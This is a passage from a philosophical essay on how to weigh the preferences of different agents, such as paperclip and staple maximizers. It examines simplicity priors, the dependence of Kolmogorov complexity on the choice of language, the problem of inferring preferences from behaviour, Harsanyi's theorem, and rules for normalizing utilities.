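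This works well for Sally and Bob, but it makes what we should do depend on whatever preferences happen to exist. If a machine on a distant planet produced one agent after another, each with a randomly chosen goal, preference utilitarians might spend their lives rearranging their part of the universe to suit the latest agents, even though those agents would never know about it.

The problem gets worse if we also count agents who might exist but don't. A possible paperclip maximizer wants there to be paperclips whether or not it ever exists. Even if we wanted to build it for its own sake, it would rather we turned its parts into paperclips if that would make more than it would ever produce. For every possible agent who wants more paperclips, another wants fewer. If they all have equal weight, their preferences cancel out, and the same is true for any other goal.

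A simplicity prior would break the tie between possible paperclip maximizers and possible paperclip minimizers, but not for a good reason. (This argument is a reconstruction.) The maximizer's program returns `n`, the number of paperclips, and the minimizer's returns `-n`. The minus sign takes eight bits, so possible maximizers would outweigh possible minimizers by 256 to 1, only because we chose to have higher numbers represent better outcomes.

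People who believe in objective moral truths could reply that these truths include the correct weights, although they would still have to argue for simplicity or complexity. Subjectivists can also defend either view, by claiming that most of us would come to share it on reflection. The examples of symphonies, thermostats and coin tosses would still be useful, because they could help us find out what we value.

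### Living with people who like paperclips

Subjectivists don't have to ignore values they don't share. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism because of the problems it has with possible people, paperclip maximizers and especially sadists. But he thinks a nice person still gives what others want some weight for its own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if we don't care for the way they live.

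Carlsmith worries that discussions of artificial intelligence can make humans seem just like the maximizer, except that we want to fill the universe with something nicer. Someone who wanted only to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible would also have a use for the atoms in our bodies. Carlsmith thinks human ethics includes a respect for boundaries between agents who want different things, which both this person and the maximizer lack.

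Carlsmith's main example is a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend most of their money on paperclips and fill their garages and back gardens with boxes of them. By ordinary liberal standards, this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. Carlsmith calls a preference about what other people do in their own domain a "meddling preference". He also imagines someone waking up in a civilisation that makes nothing but paperclips, where nobody suffers but there is little happiness. He thinks it plausible that this person should mostly leave the inhabitants alone, even if able to take over and put their factories to better use. This tolerance would not extend to torturing someone in a private garage, because the victim has boundaries too.

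Carlsmith then supposes that the sect becomes richer and more powerful through honest trade, until most of the resources of the future will go to paperclips. Everyone else keeps far more space than people have today. He considers this a catastrophic waste, but very different from the sect killing its neighbours and taking their property. We may compete with the peaceful sect for unclaimed galaxies, but we can't justify violence against it as self-defence, as we could against a violent sect. So we can think paperclips have almost no value and still have strong reasons to leave alone the people who want them.

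These reasons may also apply to AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, once proposed that a very powerful AI should do what all of humanity would want after reflection. Carlsmith suspects that the arguments for including all humans, such as fairness, also support including AIs with different values if they deserve moral concern and already share the world with us. If we excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, we could exclude many humans for the same reason, and perhaps everyone except the powerful AI's programmers.

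Carlsmith accepts that deciding what to tolerate probably requires specific human values, and he doesn't claim that boundaries are neutral. Respect for boundaries also leaves some conflicts unresolved. He asks whether a society may tax rich paperclip lovers to help large numbers of poor staple lovers. Property rights alone won't settle this, and a defender of complexity could say that such cases are why we need a theory of weight. The same person might ask why joy, beauty and love should have a better claim to unclaimed galaxies than paperclips do, if not because they are more complex. Carlsmith's answer is that he values them more.

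Tomasik says he is toying with the idea of devoting 25% of his effort to satisfying everyone's preferences, whatever they are, and the rest to what he cares about himself. The 25% is his own choice, as a subjectivist would expect, and he would still have to decide how to divide it between agents who want paperclips and agents who want staples.

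## Whether simplicity can be measured without an arbitrary choice

A preference that has a short description in one reference language can have a long one in another. Using description length to divide steel between agents who want paperclips and agents who want staples would avoid judging which of the two is more worthwhile, but it would still require choosing a language. Anyone who weighs preferences by their simplicity or complexity needs a reason to prefer one language or to think that the choice doesn't matter.

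### The invariance theorem

The usual reason for thinking it doesn't matter is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proved in the 1960s. For any two programming languages that can express every possible computation, there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *c*

for every *x*, where *K*₁(*x*) and *K*₂(*x*) are the description lengths of *x* in the two languages. To prove it, we write an interpreter in language 1, which is a program that reads programs in language 2 and carries them out. If we put this interpreter in front of any program in language 2, we get a program in language 1 that does the same thing. So the shortest description in language 1 is never longer than the shortest in language 2 plus the interpreter. The same is true in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

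For long objects, this constant hardly matters. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. His example was the text of *War and Peace*, for which a few hundred bits are trivial.

They matter if a preference's weight halves with each extra bit. Suppose two languages give the following lengths for two preferences, A and B.

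| | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 30 bits | 40 bits | A weighs 1,024 times as much as B |
| Language 2 | 45 bits | 30 bits | B weighs 32,768 times as much as A |

The lengths differ by 15 bits for A and by 10 for B, so both differences are within a constant of 15 bits. In general, a constant of *c* bits allows one length to rise by *c* while the other falls by *c*, so switching languages can change the ratio of the weights by a factor of up to 2²ᶜ. With a constant of 300 bits, which Kolmogorov would have considered reasonable, that factor is about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

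The theorem does settle some comparisons. If A is more than 2*c* bits shorter than B in one language, it is also shorter in the other. A human being's preferences may take so many more bits to describe than a paperclip maximizer's that the maximizer's are simpler in every language we would seriously consider. But the maximizer would then outweigh all of humanity in each of those languages, which is not a reason to favour the method.

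The theorem would also be more useful if weight were inversely proportional to length. If two preferences took one million and two million bits, a constant of 500 bits would change the ratio of their weights by less than a tenth of a percent. However, the weights would still depend heavily on the language when descriptions are short. In the table, A would weigh a third more than B in language 1 and a third less in language 2.

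### Data for beliefs but not for weights

People who use the simplicity prior to make predictions know that it depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so a prior based on Python favours another zero. But in a suitably "gruesome" language, the second program is shorter, so a prior based on that language favours a one.

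The standard reply is that the disagreement disappears as data accumulate. Suppose A and B in the table are hypotheses instead of preferences, and A is true. Someone who uses language 2 starts with odds of 32,768 to 1 against A. If each observation is twice as likely under A as under B, the odds are even after 15 observations and 1,024 to 1 in favour of A after 25. This person needs 25 observations to make up for a poor choice of language. Similarly, when a simplicity prior predicts the digits of a string that some program can produce, changing the language changes the upper limit on the number of mistakes only by a constant.

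If A and B are preferences, there is nothing comparable to observe. We may already know that one agent wants A and another wants B, and know everything about how they will behave. The ratio of their weights is then 1,024 to 1 or 1 to 32,768, depending on the language, and it stays that way. (This argument is a reconstruction, as is most of what follows about weights, because the technical literature is about prediction and inference.)

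The choice of language can severely distort a related measure. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by how much reward it would earn in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. Like the sum in preference utilitarianism, the score is a weighted sum, and its weights are never corrected using data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the score is "entirely subjective". For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a language for describing environments that makes the score almost as high as possible. For an agent that does nothing, one such language gives a very short description to an environment that copies the usual mixture of environments until the agent does something, and then never gives any reward again.

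Such a language needn't look very strange. Leike and Hutter calculate that, in a typical case, it needs about ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. They consider requiring that any acceptable language have a short interpreter in some reference language, and vice versa, but point out that someone would still have to choose the reference language.

They also show that the choice of language can do harm even when there are data. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a simplicity prior to predict its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. With a bad prior, it may expect to lose all future reward if it tries anything new, so it never does, and never learns that this expectation is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and reports that making it explore more helps. But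 we could not learn how much an agent's wish for staples matters through more exploration.

Another proposal is to start from what we already know. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests placing all our scientific knowledge before any new data, so that the combined string is long and the choice of language makes little difference to predictions. We could similarly measure how many bits it takes to describe each preference to someone who already knows all of science. "Paperclip" would then have a short description. But scientific knowledge corrects a prior only on matters it provides evidence about, and it includes no measurements of moral weight.

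We might treat our moral judgments about cases as data. If a language gives a maximizer more weight than all of humanity, we could count that against the language and try another. But if we keep changing languages until the weights match our judgments, the judgments determine the weights and simplicity contributes very little.

Some doubt whether simplicity should guide decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) grants that learning theory offers a justification for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, but finds its broader relevance to decision making unclear. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says much the same about its relevance to choosing policies. Both papers are about people who must act without knowing which hypothesis is true. Using simplicity to weigh preferences we already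 know takes it even further from its original purpose of choosing between explanations.

### Concepts

Languages differ most obviously in which concepts they have words for. In English, "paperclip" takes nine letters and "hydrogen" eight. At eight bits per letter, an agent who wants as much hydrogen as possible has 256 times the weight of a paperclip maximizer. In a language with words only for particles and their positions, hydrogen is still fairly easy to describe, but a paperclip requires a long description of its shape, its material and perhaps what people use it for. If describing a paperclip takes 5,000 more bits than describing hydrogen (an invented figure), the hydrogen maximizer has about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ times the weight of the paperclip maximizer.

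Allowing only languages with sensible concepts might avoid this, but it is hard to say which concepts are sensible, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955. He defined "grue" to apply to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Similarly, we can define a "clipple" as something that is a paperclip before 2100 or a staple from 2100 on, and a "staplip" as something that is a staple before 2100 or a paperclip from 2100 on. In English, wanting paperclips is simpler than wanting clipples, because describing clipples takes paperclips, staples and a date.

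But someone who grew up with the words "clipple" and "staplip" would say the reverse. To this person, wanting clipples is simple, while wanting paperclips means wanting clipples before 2100 and staplips from then on. The definition of "paperclip" in that language mentions a date, just as the definition of "clipple" does in ours, so the date doesn't show which preference is simpler. Neth notes that programming languages have the same problem, since how simple something is depends on which operations are primitive.

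### Which version of a preference to measure

Even after choosing a language, we have to decide which utility function to describe in it. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the program `n`, where `n` is the number of paperclips, represents the same preferences as `2*n+7`, which is four characters longer. A natural solution is to use the shortest program for any of the equivalent functions.

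Whether two functions are equivalent depends on what we count as part of a preference. Suppose one maximizer's utility is `n`, the number of paperclips, and another's is `n**.5`, the square root of that number. Both always want more paperclips, but the second is cautious and would rather have 500,000 for certain than an even chance of a million or none, while the first is indifferent. If only the ranking of outcomes matters, the two have the same preference and `n` is its shortest program. If attitudes to gambles matter too, the cautious maximizer's program is four characters longer, and at eight bits per character it has less than a four-billionth of the other's weight. There is no obvious reason why caution should reduce its weight so much.

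A similar problem arises with goals that an agent reaches in steps. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 for each finished paperclip. We could instead give it 1/2 for cutting the wire and 1/2 for bending it, and take back the first half if the wire is lost or never bent. If the machine doesn't discount later rewards, it will behave exactly the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a general theorem that behaviour alone can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only in such bonuses for reaching intermediate states, even if we know that the agent plans well. The machine's two reward functions have different description lengths, and we can't tell from its behaviour which one to measure.

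Another problem is that description length isn't computable. Suppose the shortest programs anyone has found for two preferences take 40 and 50 bits. The first preference appears to have 1,024 times the weight of the second. If a programmer then finds a 35-bit program for the second, that preference will appear to have 32 times the weight of the first, though neither agent has changed. If we use the shortest program known so far, weights depend on how hard people have looked. If we only count programs that finish within a certain time, somebody has to choose the time limit.

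The simplicity prior can't be computed, but for prediction, people often reply that we can approximate it with something computable. Neth argues that this conflicts with the reply that the choice of language stops mattering with enough data, because different computable approximations don't always converge, however much data they get. So defenders of the prior must either accept that the choice of language can matter permanently or use a prior that nobody can compute. Someone who uses the prior for moral weights has to accept both problems, because no data make the weights converge.

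### Reversed preferences

Reversing a preference takes very few bits in any reasonable language, since a minus sign is enough, as it was for turning a possible paperclip maximizer into a minimizer. This is a serious problem for weighing preferences by simplicity.

In a language with 32 symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits. Suppose the wish for suffering takes one more symbol to write than the wish for no suffering. It then has 1/32 of the weight, so 33 people who want suffering outweigh one person who wants none. It makes no difference how much suffering they want, why they want it or who would suffer.

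Even this assumes that the cruel preference is the one that needs the minus sign. If a program measures suffering and returns `s`, it represents someone who wants as much suffering as possible. The compassionate person's program is then `-s`, and the cruel preference has 32 times the weight of the compassionate one.

We could avoid the problem by using a language in which reversing a preference takes thousands of bits, but such a language would need a very long code for a minus sign. To make only cruel reversals take that many bits, we would have to build a list of cruel preferences into the language, and the moral distinction would then come from that list rather than from simplicity.

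### Preferences and mistakes

So far we have assumed that we know what each agent wants. But people make mistakes, so we can't infer their preferences directly from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether we could use a simplicity prior to distinguish the parts of a person's behaviour that reflect preferences from those that are errors of reasoning.

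A policy is a list of what a person does in every situation. It can be split into a reward function, which specifies how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy.

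Suppose Anna says she wants to save for a house but spends a tenth of her wages on lottery tickets. Here are five ways to split her policy.

| What Anna wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A house | Sensibly, except that she overestimates her chance of winning |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To do, at each moment, anything except what she does | As badly as possible |
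| Not to have a house | Sensibly, with the same mistake about lotteries, but always in pursuit of the opposite of what she wants |

All five are compatible with everything Anna does. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour if we choose the right planner. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know her whole policy. Whatever we did to help Anna, our help would be at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could make, judged by some goal she might have.

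Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't favour the first row. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows consist of the policy plus a few simple instructions, such as "want nothing" or "reward whatever the policy does", so they are close to the shortest possible.

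The first row is probably longer, because it has to say how large each of Anna's biases is, and people's biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and the same person may change their mind. A split that seems reasonable to us therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture. If the policy took 1,000 bits, the second row 1,020 and the first row 1,400 (these figures are also invented), the prior would make the view that Anna wants nothing 2³⁸⁰ times as probable as the first row.

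The last row is the problem of reversed preferences again. We get it from the first row by reversing both the reward function and the planner, which takes only a few bits. So even if we somehow excluded the second, third and fourth rows, simplicity would barely distinguish between Anna wanting a house and Anna wanting not to have one.

These results also depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the reasonable split is the shortest in some languages, such as one where the single symbol "0" stands for it. They restrict their argument to languages that can briefly express operations like reversing a function. This is sensible, but someone who wants simplicity to pick out the reasonable split would have to reject the restriction and choose a language that already contains the answer.

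Which row is right matters a great deal for preference utilitarianism. If Anna wants nothing, she has no preference to weigh. If she wants to do exactly what she does, she always gets what she wants and nobody needs to help her. If she wants to do anything else, her preference is frustrated at every moment of her life. We have to know what her preference is before we can weigh it by its simplicity, and we can't use simplicity to identify it.

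One objection is that people work out each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. They call them normative assumptions and think a few simple ones might be enough. Oesterheld's method includes one, since it involves working out what a roughly rational chooser would have been trying to achieve. That assumption, rather than simplicity, rules out the planner that always aims at the opposite of what it wants.

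More recent work tends to confirm that the answer depends on our assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, even if we assume a particular link between preferences and behaviour, and that any simple assumption about human beings will be partly false. For example, most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, but much of the evidence suggests they don't. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and computer scientists deal with the problem and finds that they add different assumptions because they have different goals.

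*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to get what it wants. If we assume only that it will do about as well in the long run as if it had known the best policy from the start, we can learn which action it prefers in each situation but not, in general, how the other actions compare. We can learn much more if we also assume that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, because the frequency of each mistake then shows how much the agent minds it. The paper acknowledges that this assumption doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

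*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that a person's values are connected as means and ends, so we can infer some of them from others, including what the person would think of disasters that have never happened. If Anna wants a house because she wants security, she probably also wants to avoid a war. This could rule out many strange interpretations of her values. But it assumes that they fit together rationally, which is another normative assumption, though a very plausible one.

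### The search for a privileged language

Defenders of simplicity could argue that one language really is better than the others. David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) gives the best-known account of what might make it better, based on the view that some properties are more natural than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, people who hold this view think that naturalness is objective, and that the same properties would have been natural without intelligent life. On Lewis's account, a few properties are perfectly natural, and others are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of those few. If he is right, "green" may really be better than "grue", and "paperclip" better than "clipple".

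This would answer Goodman, but it gives awkward weights. If the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, then the privileged language has a short description of hydrogen and a long one of paperclips. Its descriptions of friendship and justice would be longer still. The language also needs rules for building complex terms out of simple ones, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Natural Properties* say that the choice of rules may make a significant difference to the final ranking. A difference of a few hundred bits would change the weights enormously.

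Lewis also used naturalness to explain laws of nature, causation and the content of thoughts. His account of the content of thoughts may give us a reason to think that a machine wants paperclips rather than clipples when its behaviour so far fits both. But this is again a reason to believe that the machine wants one thing rather than another, not a reason to give its wish more weight.

We could average over all languages instead of choosing one. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to do this in a principled way. He begins with a record of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary computer, the probability that a random program prints this record is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But we can build a second computer that prints the record whenever its program is "0", and otherwise drops the initial "1" and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. On this computer, the probability is more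 than one half. The second computer seems unnatural, and Müller tries to explain why.

Müller noticed that the second computer can imitate the first with one extra bit, while the first needs about a million bits to imitate the second. Perhaps unnatural computers are the ones that are hard to imitate. So he imagined a random walk. We start at any computer and feed it random bits, and whenever those bits make it imitate another computer, we move to that one. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, we could use these shares as weights in the average. Unnatural computers would get very little weight because the walk would rarely reach them.

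The walk never settles into stable long-run probabilities when all computers are included. Müller constructs an endless series of computers in which the chance of moving to the next one is 1/2 at the first, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that enters the series has at least about a 29% chance of following it forever. The walk does settle for some smaller collections of computers, but someone has to choose which collection to use.

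Müller thinks any similar attempt must fail. To describe a box of gas as a string of digits, we could list the positions of the particles first and then their velocities, or the other way round. Switching the order renames every possible state of the gas, and any rule that picks out a natural collection of computers under one set of names picks out a different collection under another. If we include all the renamed computers to avoid favoring any set of names, strings that we can turn into each other by renaming must get equal probabilities. There are infinitely many such strings, so each would need a probability of zero.

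The same argument applies to preferences. For every language in which wanting paperclips is simpler than wanting staples, there is another in which the two words are swapped and wanting staples is simpler. An average that treated both languages alike would give the two preferences equal weight. If it treated all renamings alike, every preference would weigh the same, and simplicity would have no effect. Favouring paperclips would require favouring some languages over others, which the average was supposed to avoid.

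The remaining reply is to accept that choosing a language is a value judgment. Oesterheld calls the prior in his formula "ultimately subjective" and says that the moral rule depends on it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that any method AI systems use to learn people's preferences already includes assumptions about what is worth caring about, and that it would be better to state them openly. A subjectivist who weighs preferences by simplicity could say that she cares about simplicity as humans see it, and choose a language with short words for the things that matter in human life.

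This would remove most of hydrogen's advantage over friendship. It wouldn't solve the problem of reversed preferences, because a language with a short word for suffering also makes it easy to describe wanting more suffering. It also leaves her free to choose almost any weights she likes. Suppose she has already decided that a sick child's wish to recover should have half of all the weight, a wish for paperclips a quarter, and a wish for staples an eighth. She can choose a language in which these wishes have the descriptions "0", "10" and "110", and every other description begins with "111". Measured in this language, their simplicity gives exactly the weights she started with. She could do the same for any finite list of preferences and get within a factor of two of whatever weights she had in mind.

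## Whether the sizes of two agents' preferences can be compared

To add up two agents' satisfaction, we need to know how much each gains or loses. The amount of steel each agent wants doesn't tell us this, although scale seems easier to measure than simplicity because it doesn't depend on the language used to describe it. In the steel case, one agent wants a single paperclip and the other wants as many staples as possible. Suppose we have to choose between a million staples and 999,999 staples with one paperclip. We then need to know whether the first paperclip is worth more to one agent than the last staple is to the other.

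### Counting items

We could give each agent one point for every item it wants and gets. The paperclip agent gains one point when it gets the first paperclip, and the staple agent loses one point when it loses the last staple, so the gain and the loss are equal.

Any change of unit breaks the tie. If we give the staple agent two points per staple, we should make a million staples. If we instead give it one point per box of a thousand staples, we should make the paperclip. As with Chris and Dorothy, neither change affects any choice the staple agent would make.

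Knowing more about two agents doesn't help us compare the sizes of their preferences. Narens and Skyrms discuss Adam and Eve, who want to know whether Adam would lose less by doing the washing than Eve would gain by not doing it. Even if each knows the other's preferences perfectly, there is no fact about the other's unit of utility for them to learn. Yet people make judgments like this all the time.

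### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

Harsanyi showed in 1955 that there is a good reason to add utilities, even though they come without a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain his aggregation theorem by dividing fruit between two people, but the steel agents serve equally well. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each agent's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions.
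- Our moral judgments about gambles meet them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

Let each agent's utility be 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Let the moral value of satisfying neither agent be 0, and of fully satisfying both be 1. (There isn't enough steel to fully satisfy both, but the argument can include imaginary outcomes.) Let *w* be the moral value of satisfying only the paperclip agent, and *v* the moral value of satisfying only the staple agent.

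Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads satisfies both agents and tails satisfies neither. In the second, heads satisfies only the paperclip agent and tails only the staple agent. Both tosses give each agent an even chance of its best outcome, so neither agent cares which we use, and they must be equally good morally. The first has an expected moral value of 1/2 and the second of (*w* + *v*)/2, so *w* + *v* = 1. Satisfying both agents is worth exactly the sum of satisfying each alone. Similar steps for partial satisfaction show that the moral value of any outcome is

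*wU*₁ + *vU*₂,

where *U*₁ is the paperclip agent's utility and *U*₂ the staple agent's.

This result is strong enough to rule out, for example, judging outcomes only by the utility of whoever is worst off. But the only constraint it places on *w* and *v* is that both are positive. We should make the paperclip if *w* is more than a millionth of *v*. Someone who accepts all three assumptions can set *w* at one half and make the paperclip, or set it at one billionth and not make it.

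Philosophers have disagreed about whether the theorem involves comparing people's utilities. John Broome argued that it assumes we can make such comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey argued that they follow from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think neither is true. Harsanyi himself thought we must act as if we could compare people's utilities, just as a rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses even when she has too little evidence to do so objectively.

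Requiring impartiality can fix the weights only if we can already compare the agents' levels of well-being. Impartiality means that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who is at which level. To apply this to the steel agents, we must know whether one is as well off with its paperclip as the other is with a million staples.

The economist Amartya Sen also objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose the staple agent is cautious, and its utility is the square root of the number of staples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the last staple is then worth about one two-millionth instead of one millionth. This may be because later staples matter less to the agent, or because it dislikes risk, and its choices between gambles don't show which.

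Harsanyi also argued that morality should follow the preferences of a sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. Tomasik asks why the chances should be equal, since we could just as well make them proportional to brain size or power. Even with equal chances, the observer still has to decide whether a paperclip would matter more to her as the paperclip agent than a last staple would as the staple agent, which is the original question.

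### Scaling from worst to best

If we score each agent's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, the first paperclip is worth as much as a million staples. Every agent has the same total at stake, however much it wants, and none can gain influence by changing units. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that this is the only way to compare people's utilities if utility just represents the strength of preferences.

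Tomasik objected that, for an agent who can only get 62 or 63 cookies, the 63rd cookie would then count as much as escaping torture. Defenders of the rule could reply that we should include more outcomes. If the cookie eater could also conceivably suffer torture, and would hate it, the 63rd cookie would take up only a tiny part of its scale. But this doesn't help if the agent is a simple machine that cares only about the 63rd cookie.

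According to the reply, the comparison also depends heavily on which outcomes are listed. The ratio of a million to one comes from including outcomes that nobody is proposing, such as using all the steel for paperclips. If we list only the two outcomes worth considering, the staple agent's worst outcome is 999,999 staples. The last staple then moves that agent from 0 to 1 on its scale, and the result is a tie again.

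A longer list can have the opposite effect. Suppose the staple agent also wants a distant star to have an even number of planets, and cares about this 999 times as much as about all million staples together. Nobody can change the number of planets. But the staples now take up only a thousandth of the agent's scale, so the rule favours the paperclip by a billion to one. (These variations on the steel case are reconstructions, as are the calculations below.)

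We could make a new list for each choice, but this can lead us in a circle. When there are only two options, the rule gives each agent who prefers one of them a single equal vote. Suppose three agents rank paperclips, staples and drawing pins as follows:

- The first prefers paperclips to staples and staples to pins.
- The second prefers staples to pins and pins to paperclips.
- The third prefers pins to paperclips and paperclips to staples.

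Two of the three prefer paperclips to staples, two prefer staples to pins, and two prefer pins to paperclips. Whatever we choose, the rule favours some alternative over it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, therefore recommend scaling utilities across all the choices a person might face, although they admit that this is much harder in practice.

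Agents can also gain by lying. If the staple agent claims that anything less than a million staples is worthless to it, the last staple appears to be worth 1, the same as the paperclip. Abram Demski points out in *Comparing Utilities* that an agent unable to lie would have reason to change its preferences to match the claim, and he wonders whether black-and-white thinking in politics is a real example.

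### Equal variance

Scaling from worst to best ignores everything in between. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors illustrate this with an example about moral theories, whose units are hard to compare for the same reason as people's. Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives a 1% chance to a theory that absolutely forbids lying and sorts almost all actions into permitted and forbidden. If both theories are scaled from 0 to 1, the difference between lying and telling the truth covers the second theory's whole scale, while saving her family covers a minute fraction of the first's. Sophie must therefore tell the murderer the truth, even though she is almost certain she should lie.

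They propose instead to make the variance of every theory's or agent's utilities equal. Variance measures how widely numbers are spread, by taking the average of their squared distances from their average. Its square root is the standard deviation. To make the variances equal, we divide each set of utilities by its standard deviation.

The steel can be divided in 1,000,001 ways, from no paperclips to a million. If we give each division the same weight, the calculation is as follows:

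1. The paperclip agent has a utility of 0 in one division and 1 in the other million. The variance is (1/1,000,001) × (1,000,000/1,000,001), or about 0.000001, so the standard deviation is about 0.001.
2. The staple agent's utilities are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000,000. The variance of *n* consecutive whole numbers is (*n*² − 1)/12, which is about 83.3 billion here, so the standard deviation is about 288,675.
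3. After division, the first paperclip is worth 1/0.001, or about 1,000. Each staple is worth 1/288,675, or about 0.00000346.
4. The rule therefore favours the paperclip by about 290 million to 1.

The paperclip agent does so well because almost every division satisfies it. Its utilities hardly vary, so the rule magnifies the one difference it cares about.

Other measures of spread give very different figures.

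| What we make equal for both agents | Value of the first paperclip, in staples |
|---|---|
| Distance from worst to average | 500,000 |
| Distance from worst to best | 1 million |
| Standard deviation | 290 million |
| Average distance between two random divisions | 170 billion |
| Average distance from the median | 250 billion |
| Distance from average to best | 500 billion |

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reject the first and last of these rules because those rules treat mirror-image preferences differently. An agent who wants no staples at all is the mirror image of the paperclip agent, since only one division satisfies the no-staples agent and only one fails to satisfy the paperclip agent. Satisfying the no-staples agent counts about a million times as much as satisfying the paperclip agent under the first rule, and about a millionth as much under the last.

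They have two main arguments for choosing variance over the other measures, both based on the idea that each agent or theory should have an "equal say". The first is geometrical. With two options, we can plot each agent as a point on a graph, with its utility for one option on the horizontal axis and for the other on the vertical axis. Agents who don't care which option we choose lie on the diagonal where the two utilities are equal. An agent's distance from this line measures how much influence it has, and the same idea works in more dimensions when there are more options. If we make the ordinary straight-line distance equal for every agent, we also make the variance equal. But if we measure distance by the largest gap in any one dimension, we equalize the range from worst to best, and if we add up the gaps, we equalize the average distance from the median. They grant that this argument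 alone doesn't settle the matter.

In the second argument, we give one agent a tiny bit of extra voting power while knowing nothing about what the other voters want. We could ask how much better the agent should expect the result to be, measured in its own scaled utility. This improvement is the same for every agent only if their utilities are scaled to have equal variance. If we instead ask how often the extra power changes the result, we should equalize the average distance between two random options. The authors think the first question is more natural, because an agent cares more about winning some votes than others.

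These arguments don't tell us how to weight the options. Suppose we give half the weight to the division with no paperclips, because it is a likely outcome, and spread the other half evenly over the rest. The ratio falls from about 290 million to about 650,000. Or suppose we toss a coin for each item to decide whether it becomes a paperclip or a staple, and use the resulting probabilities as weights. A result with no paperclips is then so unlikely that the ratio has more than 150,000 digits. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would use the probabilities a person starts with, before she has any evidence. This is reasonable for one person comparing moral theories, but two agents may start with different probabilities. The authors reply that adding up people's preferences requires one fixed set of probabilities anyway.

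Equal variance also gives odd results for large demands. Suppose the paperclip agent wants at least 750,000 paperclips and sees no value in fewer. Satisfying it is then worth about 2.3, while the staples we would give up are worth about 2.6, so we should refuse. If the agent instead wants all million, satisfying it is worth about 1,000 and the staples only about 3.5, so we should give it all the steel. The demand for all million counts exactly as much as the wish for a single paperclip, because both depend on one division in a million.

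Demski reports that equal variance removes the incentive to lie if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. An agent that exaggerates increases its variance, and the rule then shrinks its utilities. In the steel case, however, only two divisions are serious candidates, and the weights don't reflect this. If the staple agent again claims that anything short of a million staples is worthless, the last staple is worth about 1,000 and ties with the paperclip. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned Demski that people rarely agree on how likely outcomes are, and Demski came to think that the scale from worst to best was probably better in practice.

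Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. He writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in a sense, because they found no clearly best rule.

### Bargaining

John Nash proposed a method in 1950 that doesn't need a common unit. We first decide what would happen if the agents failed to agree, and measure each agent's gain relative to that outcome. We then choose the outcome with the largest product of gains.

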